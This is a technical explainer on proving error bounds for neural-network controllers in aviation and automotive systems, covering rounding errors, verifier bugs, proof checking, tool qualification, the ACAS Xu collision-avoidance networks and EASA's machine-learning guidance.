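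For ordinary networks ρ may be negligible, but a developer has to calculate it to know. Murray tested a robustness checker whose formal verification covered only networks running in exact arithmetic. Murray searched around the test images on normally trained networks and found no false certificates at the usual disturbance sizes. Murray then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. A controller could have a milder form of this problem if its developer forgot to scale the inputs and large intermediate values nearly cancelled.

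In Murray's tests, allowing for rounding usually reduced the share of inputs certified only slightly. For handwritten digits, it fell from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. For a harder set of colour images, it fell from 46 to 19 per cent, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 33 per cent. The method certified no inputs at 16 bits.

Small processors often use integers instead, which means quantising the network, or rounding its weights and intermediate values to a few bits. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the resulting change in the ACAS Xu networks' outputs, using 6, 8 or 10 bits for each hidden neuron's output. When each input could vary by 0.012 either way, the proved range for this change was 1.4 wide on average. When inputs could vary by 0.102, it was 706 wide, while an older method proved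 a narrower range of 435. For a slightly smaller input region, the paper's range was almost the same with 6 bits as with 10, so its width came mostly from the method rather than quantisation.

A developer could cut X into small boxes to get the tighter result everywhere. If each of the five inputs had a range of 1, this would require about 147 million boxes and take about five months at the measured 0.094 seconds per box. It may be simpler to prove ε for the quantised network directly. The bound then includes the quantisation error, and integer arithmetic gives the same answer on every processor that follows the same rules. However, Teuber and colleagues note that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

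### Wrong answers from verifiers

The verifier may also have bugs. In the annual verification competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. Ladner and colleagues explain that if two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. They therefore penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

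Rounding complicates even this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, only a counterexample that meets the limits exactly can invalidate another tool's proof.

Competition results show that wrong answers from verifiers are a practical concern. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists 403 "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)" for Marabou, the verifier that Mathiesen and colleagues used in their box algorithm. "CE" means counterexample, so some of the 403 may be correct answers with a missing file, and the count doesn't give a precise error rate.

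*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers more directly, using networks that contain counterexamples hidden from the usual attacks. It revealed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the last of which won the last two competitions. The 2025 competition used problems from this benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues list many of them as proved, some by three tools. The benchmark's proposers stated that every problem had a hidden counterexample. If so, all of those proofs are wrong. Running a second verifier is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, particularly when the two verifiers use similar methods.

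### Checking the proof

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that verifying a neural network verifier would be close to infeasible, because mature verifiers are large libraries that run on several platforms. Instead, some verifiers output a proof that a much smaller program, called a proof checker, can confirm. A counterexample doesn't need such a proof, since anyone can check it by running the network on it.

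For a ReLU network, such a proof can be a list of branches with a short calculation for each. Suppose the verifier must rule out an error e of 0.1 or more in one branch, and has already established that e ≤ 2z + 0.03 and z ≤ 0.03 for some neuron value z. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives e ≤ 0.09, which contradicts e ≥ 0.1. The solver may have searched a long time for the multiplier 2, but the checker only has to multiply and add to verify this branch. It must also confirm that the branches cover every case.

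Checking a proof helps only if the checker is more trustworthy than the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could cause errors there too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first certified proof checker for neural networks.

Proofs can be enormous, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that verifiers must switch off some of their shortcuts while producing them. It proposes splitting the proof into one part showing that a simplified network has the required property and another showing that the simplification covers everything the original can do. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove unnecessary steps from a proof, which adds 7 to 20 per cent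 to the verifier's running time.

In the box algorithm, Marabou only solves one query per box. Another program calculates the tangents and remainders and tracks which boxes are finished. If that program omitted a box or made a remainder too small, the bound ε could be false even if every individual proof were correct. The developer would need to check separately that the remainders are correct and that the boxes cover X.

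### Tool qualification

DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if they use it to eliminate, reduce or automate one of the standard's activities and nobody verifies its output. Its companion on tools, DO-330, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level depends on the DAL and on what could go wrong:

| Use of the tool | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
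|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and its result also justifies dropping other activities | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error in the one check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A verifier used only to show the tailplane network's accuracy would need qualification at TQL-5. At that level, the developer states what the tool must do in this project and tests that it does, but needs no evidence of how the tool was written. Networks with hidden counterexamples would make good tests. If the developer also relies on the proof to drop another verification activity, the verifier needs TQL-4 at DAL A and B, which adds evidence about the tool's own requirements and development. That evidence would be hard to assemble for α,β-CROWN, which relies on the PyTorch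 machine-learning library, graphics-processor software and, for some problems, a commercial solver.

If a proof checker verifies the verifier's output, the developer should be able to qualify the checker, a much smaller program, instead of the verifier. The certification authority would still have to agree to this, and the program that sets up the problem would need its own check or qualification.

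ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by a different method. Engineers first decide whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, as a fault in a verifier could. They then rate their confidence that they would notice the tool's mistake. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), medium gives TCL2, and low gives TCL3. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 used on an ASIL D function, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

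If the braking team has no other check on the verifier's 0.2 m/s² bound, the verifier probably belongs at TCL3. An independent proof checker could lower the level to TCL1. Ordinary tests of the network against the reference might also reveal a false bound, but probably not one that fails only in a tiny region.

### From the verified network to the binary

Training software normally saves the network in an exchange format, a code generator turns that file into C, and a compiler turns the C into a binary. Manino and colleagues point out that exchange formats such as ONNX leave out details of the arithmetic, so the generator has to choose them.

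The most direct check would be to prove the property on the C code. Manino and colleagues tried eight automatic software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11 per cent of the programs, wrong on 3 per cent and gave no verdict on the rest. With so few verdicts, and about one in five of them wrong, these tools can't yet replace a network verifier.

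A more promising approach is to set the allowed rounding error first and then generate code that stays within it. Teuber and colleagues did this for the robot that approaches a wall, whose safety proof allows errors of up to 0.25 in its speed and in its measured position. A plain 32-bit version of the speed formula took 68 processor cycles and had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054, far smaller than necessary. Daisy is a tool that chooses the number of bits for each variable and proves a limit on the total rounding error. The code it generated met the 0.25 limit with at most 17 bits per variable and 30 cycles.

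The saving was much smaller for real networks. For the cruise controller, with about 12,000 parameters, Daisy still needed 31 or 32 bits, and the time per command did not change. The two collision-avoidance networks needed about 42 bits.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* (Harikishan, 2024) combines a similar code generator with reachability analysis. The analysis proved 7 of 12 control systems safe for a limited time when it allowed 0.001 for rounding error, and 8 when it allowed 0.00001. If the safety argument compares the network with a reference, the developer also has to allow for the approximation error.

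A bound proved for C code carries over to the compiled code if the compiler preserves the program's behaviour. CompCert, an optimising C compiler, comes with a proof that it does, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Such proofs have taken a lot of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proof took eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

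AI is reducing the effort that such proofs take. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because a small checker rejects any invalid proof. Murray developed the machine-checked rounding theory with AI tools, so the approach already works for some of the mathematics an error bound needs. Murray's certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python, has not yet been proved correct this way. The C code generated for a network is often shorter than the certifier.

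Testers can also check the binary against the rounding limit. If the tailplane binary's output differs from a high-precision calculation of the same network by more than 0.00018 degrees, something is wrong.

The weights can also change after installation. Flipping a single bit can turn 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, into 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum, a short number computed from the weights, lets the system detect most such changes when it starts and at intervals afterwards. The developer can store the same checksum with the proof to show that the installed weights are the ones the verifier analysed.

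### Retraining

Retraining voids the bound, even if test accuracy improves, because the proof applies only to the old weights. The simplest response is to run the proof again. For the tailplane network, that means checking 8,000 table cells, which is easy to automate.

If the original proof took a lot of work, the developer can compare the new network with the old one. If the old network is within ε of the reference and the new one is proved to be within η of the old, the new one is within ε + η of the reference. However, the added errors from several updates could use up the tolerance, and each comparison must also be proved over all of X.

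In a closed loop, the two networks soon receive different inputs because their first commands differ. Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore require the outputs to differ by at most Lδ + ε whenever the inputs differ by at most δ, where ε bounds the difference between the two networks' outputs on the same input. To check this condition, they join both networks into one larger network that outputs the input difference and the output difference, then run an ordinary verifier on it.

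For a linear system whose next state is Ax + Bu, they prove that after k steps the two versions are at most

‖B‖ε (q^k − 1)/(q − 1), with q = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L,

apart. If the old system always stayed further than this from any unsafe state, the new one is safe for those k steps as well. With ‖A‖ = 1, ‖B‖ = 0.05, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.29 after 20 steps but 689 after 100. The method can transfer a safety proof for a short manoeuvre, such as the rocket landing they tested, but hardly for a process that runs all day.

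### Inputs outside the domain

The input monitor that keeps inputs outside X away from the tailplane network only has to compare airspeed, altitude and weight with their limits, but it can still go wrong. A faulty calculation upstream can produce NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number". Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a monitor that rejects values below the minimum or above the maximum will let NaN through, while one that accepts only values between the limits will block it.

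X may also have a shape that separate range checks on each variable cannot describe. The reactor's region fills only about a third of its four-dimensional box, so range checks on the four concentrations would accept many states that the bound does not cover. The developer must either give the monitor a formula for the region itself or use a smaller box inside it.

In the reactor's safety argument, the state never leaves the region if the model is right. An alarm from the monitor is therefore evidence that the model, a sensor or the estimated region is wrong, and engineers should investigate it even if nothing bad happened.

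The system needs a fallback for inputs the monitor rejects. Moving the input to the nearest edge of X keeps the network within its bound, but the resulting command is meant for a different state. The original controller is a better fallback if there is time and memory to run it, although storing a 2-gigabyte table would defeat the purpose of replacing it. Inside X, a safety net can serve as a smaller fallback wherever the proof failed.

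A simple backup controller is often more practical, but it must be able to keep the system safe from the state in which it takes over. A backup that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s, so a monitor that switches to it with only 70 m left acts too late. The backup and the switching code also need assurance suited to the hazard, because the system relies on them when the network can't be trusted.

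Engineers can monitor the network's commands as well as its inputs. Teuber and colleagues use formulas derived from a control envelope to verify networks in advance, but engineers first used such formulas to check each command on a running system. Such a monitor needs no proof about the network, only a safe command to substitute when the check fails.

None of these monitors detects a plausible but wrong reading. Suppose the airspeed sensor shows 180 knots when the true speed is 240, and both are inside X. If the table changes by 0.02 degrees per knot, the tailplane angle is off by about 1.2 degrees, 12 times the network's permitted error. The lookup table would give an angle within 0.1 degrees of the network's for the same wrong reading. The aircraft therefore still needs its existing protection against bad readings, such as taking the middle value from three sensors, but the bound shows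 that this protection need not be much stronger for the network than for the table.

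## What happened when collision-avoidance tables were replaced by networks?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the successor to TCAS II, which warns airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the US Federal Aviation Administration has accepted ACAS Xa, Europe approved it in March 2025, and airlines are installing it as they renew their avionics. Both versions use tables to select advisories. Researchers have trained prototype networks to replace the tables, and often use these networks to test verification methods.

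### Compressing the table

To make such a table, engineers model an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. A program then scores every advisory in every state, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the best one.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses the table of turn advisories for ACAS Xu. The table's seven inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn) and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

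The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrinks it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million points still take over 2 gigabytes, and older avionics would need something below about 120 megabytes. A simpler method was enough for an early version of ACAS Xa, because many states in its tables have identical scores, but it did not work for the turn tables. Decision trees also worked poorly. Every tree under 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table at more than 6 per cent of the points.

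A network with about 600,000 weights took only 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table at 2.02 per cent of the points. But it was 50 times slower than a table lookup, so Julian and colleagues divided the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs at each decision, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

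The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, and two changes to the training corrected this:

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.85 |
| With a sharp penalty moved out of the networks | 1.56 |
| Also trained to allow for in-flight score adjustments | 1.45 |

The penalty discourages the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. It lowers the clear-of-conflict score by 15 or more inside a band of states with sharp edges, which a continuous network can't reproduce. The team therefore removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to apply it to the network's output. The final difference between 1.47 and 1.45 is about 20 encounters in 10 million, so the networks and the table are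 practically equal on this measure.

### When does a score error change the advisory?

Recall that a proved bound of ε on the scores guarantees the table's choice of advisory only where the table's best score leads its second-best by more than 2ε. (Some versions of the system use costs, so the lowest number wins, but the condition is the same.)

This condition is hard to meet for ACAS Xu. The large network's typical error was 0.923, about 5 per cent of the spread in the scores. Even if its worst error were no larger, the best advisory would need a lead of more than 1.85, and Julian and colleagues report that the lead is small in many states. The true worst-case error ε must be much larger for any network that has to learn the penalty. A continuous network's error must reach about 7.5 near a jump of 15, so the guarantee would cover only states where the best advisory leads by more than 15.

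Agreement on the advisory is therefore the better measure, and a developer can improve it without reducing the score errors. Julian and colleagues changed the training to penalize the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high. Errors in the opposite directions widen the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so they don't change which one the network chooses. The change raised the network's agreement with the table's turn advisories from 72 to 74 per cent under ordinary training to 90 to 94 per cent.

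The overall agreement rate can still overstate how well a network has learned the table. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95 per cent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network can agree with the table there without having learned much. At short range, where most advisories are strong turns, the advisories' scores are closer together and agreement is lower.

A bound on the error in the scores has one advantage over a guarantee that the network picks the right advisory in each state, which is that it still holds when scores are averaged. Because sensors are imprecise, ACAS Xu averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in, and it can combine scores for several intruders. A weighted average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε. Picking the right advisory in each state doesn't ensure the right choice after averaging, because the average also depends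 on the gaps between the advisories' scores.

### Ten properties

Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did not compare the 45 networks with the table. They wrote down ten properties that a sensible system should have and used their verifier to search for inputs that violate them. Seven of the ten show the range of results:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
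| Intruder just ahead and approaching | Some turn | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder just ahead, flying away more slowly | Some turn | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near, coming from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict cost stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
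| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Out of time on the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Weak left or clear of conflict | False for the one network tested |

The other three properties each concerned one network, and the verifier proved all of them. The team judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the team planned to retrain that network.

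These were impressive proofs for 2017, when general-purpose solvers failed on most simpler questions about the same networks. But the properties cover little of what the system has to do. The property in the first row applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft near top speed. That is about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same altitude, they will collide in less than a second and no turn can prevent it. The property is a reasonable check for a gross error, but proving it does not show that the system avoids collisions. Only the property in the sixth row covered a network's whole input range, and the verifier ran out of time on it.

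### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advisories can still come within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude. They assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

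The program starts from every possible near collision and works backwards, one second at a time. At each step it keeps only the earlier states in which a network would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision. If the chain reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the program has found a path from a normal start to a near collision.

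The program rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them, so that the number of possible inputs is finite. It can then run the network on each rounded input, without the bounds that other verifiers need. Whenever the program found a collision, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

Bak and Tran had divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups and hoped to prove that none was reachable, but the program usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the equipped aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network ordered a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still passed within about 310 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that the aircraft can turn earlier.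 The choice of turn also matters, because under the same equations of motion, a strong left turn when the intruder came into range would have kept the aircraft more than 6,000 feet apart.

In the second, worse case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned. The network's right-turn advisory took the equipped aircraft back across the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other. A third collision probably arose from the way the system encodes angles. An intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees as it passes directly behind, although it has hardly moved, and at that moment the advisory changed from weak left to strong right.

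None of this contradicts the proofs in *Reluplex*. Each proved property covers one decision in a small set of states, whereas a collision results from dozens of successive decisions. In the tail chase, the network's output was a weak right turn 47 times in a row, and none of the ten properties rules that out. Katz and colleagues point out that properties chosen by a designer leave out how the system behaves over time, and they recommend deriving properties from a model of the aircraft's motion.

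Bak and Tran also simulated encounters from random starting states, under the same ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most runs of that size would have found none. Across 150 million encounters of each kind, the fastest equipped aircraft in a collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

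The search also produced a proof for a smaller domain, in which the equipped aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. If the system rounds its inputs, the aircraft is never within 500 feet of an intruder at any of the program's once-per-second distance checks. The proof took 32 minutes and does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs.

The paper's title attributes the collisions to the compression, but Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table. The table might have advised a turn the other way, or it might have led to the same collisions.

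### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, took the table as the specification and set out to show that their system follows it. They kept a safety net, which is the part of the table covering every region where the network might give a wrong advisory. In flight, a check module looks for the current state in the safety net. If the state is there, the system uses the table's advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

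To find those regions, the team cut the input space into boxes with table entries at their corners. A network passes a box if it can give only advisories that the table gives there. The team first used bound propagation, which took about 15 minutes, then ran slower, complete verifiers on the undecided boxes for two to three days. They added any box that failed to the safety net.

The two selected networks agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of entries, which would be poor for a collision-avoidance system that relied on the networks alone. With the safety net, the agreement rate affects only how much of the table the aircraft has to store.

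The proof covers every state inside each box, including those between table entries. But where the table's advisory changes within a box, such as from a left turn at one corner to a right turn at another, the network may output either one anywhere in the box. About 13 per cent of the boxes contain more than one table advisory, so a pass guarantees a single advisory only in the other 87 per cent.

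The larger restriction is on speed and timing. Damour and colleagues checked 304,000 boxes, all for aircraft at the same altitude, with the equipped aircraft at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. They argue that this is usually the worst case, because slower aircraft mostly get similar advisories. But a proof must cover every case, and in the most troubling collisions Bak and Tran found, the equipped aircraft flew at less than 150 feet per second and the intruder at more than 1,100. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 billion boxes. At the same rate, the complete verifiers would need over 600 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work.

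### Checking every grid point

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) run the network at every grid point of the table instead of using a verifier, and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that they have checked.

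Safety nets were built for two open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS, which gives turn advisories, uses 40 networks, and VCAS, which gives climb and descent advisories, uses nine. Training the networks to predict only the best advisory in each state worked much better than training them to predict the advisories' scores.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
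| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| One byte per grid point, without a network | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The last row, a simple calculation from the number of grid points, undermines the case for a network in these two systems. An aircraft that needs only the winning advisory can store it for every point in less space than either safety net takes. Each HCAS network occupies about 84 kilobytes and replaces 54 kilobytes of advisories. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, but that table covers a much larger problem and holds a score for every advisory.

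The VCAS corrections are so large because each one takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. Half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories, so the plain list could also be cut to about 17 MiB.

Checking every point has a practical advantage over a verifier's proof. Testers can repeat the check on the aircraft's own processor with the final binary, so it would cover the processor's rounding, the compiler and the code that looks up the corrections. Checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour at the speed measured on a workstation, and longer on a slower flight computer.

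### Is the error really zero?

Christensen and colleagues describe the result as 100 per cent correct across the discretised operating domain, and say it therefore meets several of EASA's objectives. The correctness claim is sound at the grid points, but whether the error is zero between them depends on what the original table does there.

If the original system also uses the nearest grid point, the safety net gives the same advisory as the original for every input, apart from ties. Julian and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu table this way. But Christensen and colleagues say that the original systems interpolate the scores between grid points, and that they deliberately round instead. If so, the two systems can choose different advisories between grid points, and nobody has bounded how often or where this happens.

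Rounding matters because the grid is coarse. HCAS divides bearing and relative heading into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change either by up to 4.5 degrees. If the intruder is 20,000 feet away, a bearing error of that size moves its apparent position sideways by almost 1,600 feet, about three times the distance that counts as a near collision. Julian and colleagues also found that a network's smooth output sometimes handled states between grid points better than the table did, and rounding gives up that advantage.

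The open-source systems are also much simpler than ACAS X. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second and covers separations of only up to 56,000 feet, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds of up to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second) and requires about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters. VCAS limits climb and descent rates to 6,000 feet per minute, while the ACAS Xa standard allows for 10,000. Networks that output only the best-scoring advisory leave out the scores for each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs to account for sensor error.

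Christensen and colleagues warn that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger. They estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. If there were again 40 parts and the networks were still right 99.65 per cent of the time, the safety net would need about 168 million corrections. In the compact format, these would take up about 3.5 gigabytes, more than the table that Julian and colleagues set out to compress. Packing the corrections more tightly would help, but the networks would probably also have to be far more accurate.

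Even perfect agreement between a network and its table shows only that the system is as safe as the table. The table that Julian and colleagues simulated allowed about 1.5 near collisions in every 10,000 encounters, and a safety net would reproduce the advisories that led to them. A closed-loop proof addresses safety more directly. Bak and Tran describe one that took 227 processor hours for networks similar to those of HCAS, with aircraft at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They then took about a minute to prove the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds, again with rounded inputs.

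The evidence for the real tables comes largely from simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters, generated from a statistical model of European traffic, that represent about thirty billion flight hours. A developer could use such results to support a safety net only if the simulated table and the safety net handled states between grid points in the same way.

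## What do aviation's new rules for machine learning require, and what has been approved?

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen and colleagues measured their safety nets against objectives from an EASA concept paper. The second issue of that concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out in March 2024. The guidance isn't law, but EASA can apply it to a project through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will deal with an unusual point.

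At Level 1, a person makes the decisions and carries them out with help from AI. At Level 2, the AI can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. A collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot is at Level 1. The tailplane network moves a control surface without human approval, so it would be at least Level 2. If the pilot cannot realistically supervise it, it might be at Level 3, advanced automation, which the 2024 guidance does not cover.

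### Learning assurance and the W

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned activities meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in training, that the trained network meets its requirements, and that it can handle new inputs and disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with design running down one side, from requirements to code, and verification running up the other. EASA draws a W, because the developer verifies the network twice, first as a trained model on the training computer and then as an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. The main steps are:

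1. Write the requirements, define the operational design domain and specify what data the project needs.
2. Collect, label and prepare the data, then divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose a type of network and a training method, then train. The validation set helps the team pick the best version.
4. Verify the trained model, mainly with the test set.
5. Convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
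6. Verify the inference model and integrate it with the sensors and other equipment.
7. Confirm that the verification was complete, and verify the requirements for the whole component.

A proof of ε belongs at step 4, and the developer must then show at step 6 that the bound still holds. EASA warns that a developer who retrains the network after step 4 may need a new test set. Dmitriev and colleagues, who retrained the runway-sign network until it passed, would probably have needed one.

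### Generalisation and requirements

In Objective LM-04, EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the average error on the training data, E_in, and the expected error in operation, E_out. EASA expects a statistical statement, for example that the gap is below a given size with 99 per cent probability. It concedes that the bounds learning theory gives for neural networks are often too large to be useful, and suggests using a large separate test set for now.

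A proved error bound gives such a limit without statistics. If no single error in X exceeds ε, no average of those errors can exceed it either. E_in and E_out both lie between 0 and ε, so

|E_out − E_in| ≤ ε.

If the tailplane network has a mean error of 0.01 degrees on its training data and a proved ε of 0.1 degrees, its expected error in operation is at most 0.1 degrees, so the gap is at most 0.09 degrees. The true gap is probably much smaller, but this limit holds with certainty for any mix of flights, as long as the inputs stay inside X.

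Objective LM-10 requires the developer to verify the trained model against its requirements. EASA recommends tests, and an analysis to confirm that they cover every requirement. Because the tests are only recommended, a developer could propose a proof for the 0.1-degree requirement instead. Objective IMP-11 requires the same verification once the inference model is part of the larger component, and EASA describes tests as necessary for this. Testers must run the component on its target hardware, then connect it to realistic sensors and interfaces. A proof could therefore replace some tests of the trained model, but not the tests of the component. DO-333 treats executable code similarly.

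### What EASA says about formal methods

EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13, the objective on robustness in adverse conditions, but adds that in current research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests that developers use them more modestly, by having a solver look for inputs that make the network fail and adding those inputs to the training data.

The remark about local evaluations is fair for image networks, where a proof usually covers small changes to one picture. But it is out of date for small controllers, because Mathiesen and colleagues have since proved bounds over whole domains with up to seven inputs.

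EASA's strongest support for formal methods comes in objective IMP-06, which requires the developer to check that converting the network for the aircraft has not harmed its properties. EASA expects this check to need specific verification methods, and gives formal methods as its example. The developer must also state in advance how far the inference model may differ from the trained one. The proved rounding limit of 0.00018 degrees for the tailplane network is a tolerance of this kind.

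Two more objectives apply to surrogate models, which stand in for a slower and more exact model. The applicant must record how accurate the exact model is (SU-01) and identify any extra uncertainty that the surrogate adds (SU-02). EASA had simulation models in mind, but both objectives apply equally well to a network that copies a controller. A proved ε is direct evidence for SU-02 but provides none for SU-01.

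### Before training and after it

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Christensen and colleagues report that it splits LM-04 into two objectives. Under S-LM-06, the developer argues before training that the network will generalise, and under SU-LM-14, the developer verifies after training that it does.

A proved ε fits SU-LM-14 because a proof about particular weights can only be made once those weights exist. Christensen and colleagues make the same argument for safety nets, and they say that bounds from learning theory are still too loose to satisfy S-LM-06 for large networks.

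The coverage argument might satisfy S-LM-06 for some small networks. Before training the reactor network, Alsmeier and colleagues fixed the spacing of their samples and limited the network's Lipschitz constant to 3.5. The error of any network within that limit could therefore be at most 0.04 moles per litre larger between the samples than at them. This is a generalisation bound set before training, and it involves no probability. It relied on an estimate of how steep the MPC law is, but for a lookup table the steepness is known exactly. EASA would still have to accept such an argument, since its guidance discusses only statistical ones.

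### Does a safety net meet the objectives by construction?

Because a safety net agrees with the table at every grid point, Christensen and colleagues conclude that it satisfies LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11 "by construction", and that it fully or partly covers at least eight other objectives. The mapping is their own, and it is more convincing for some objectives than for others:

| Objective | Their argument | How well it holds |
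|---|---|---|
| LM-04, generalisation | The error is zero at every grid point | Well, because the system rounds every input to a grid point |
| LM-10, requirements on the trained model | They compared every point with the table | Very well, since this is exhaustive testing |
| LM-12, stability | The check includes every edge case | Partly, because it compares no point with its neighbours |
| LM-13, robustness | The check includes every corner case, and range checks catch other inputs | Partly, since something else must handle the inputs that the range checks reject |
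| IMP-11, requirements on the integrated component | The same check | Only after testers repeat it on the target hardware with realistic interfaces |

Sensor noise could cause instability that the stability argument does not rule out. In the open-source turn-advisory system, two bearings a fraction of a degree apart can round to grid points 9 degrees apart, where the table may list opposite turns. The safety net would be unstable there even if it reproduced the table perfectly. A developer could find such places by comparing neighbouring entries, but would have to change the table to remove them.

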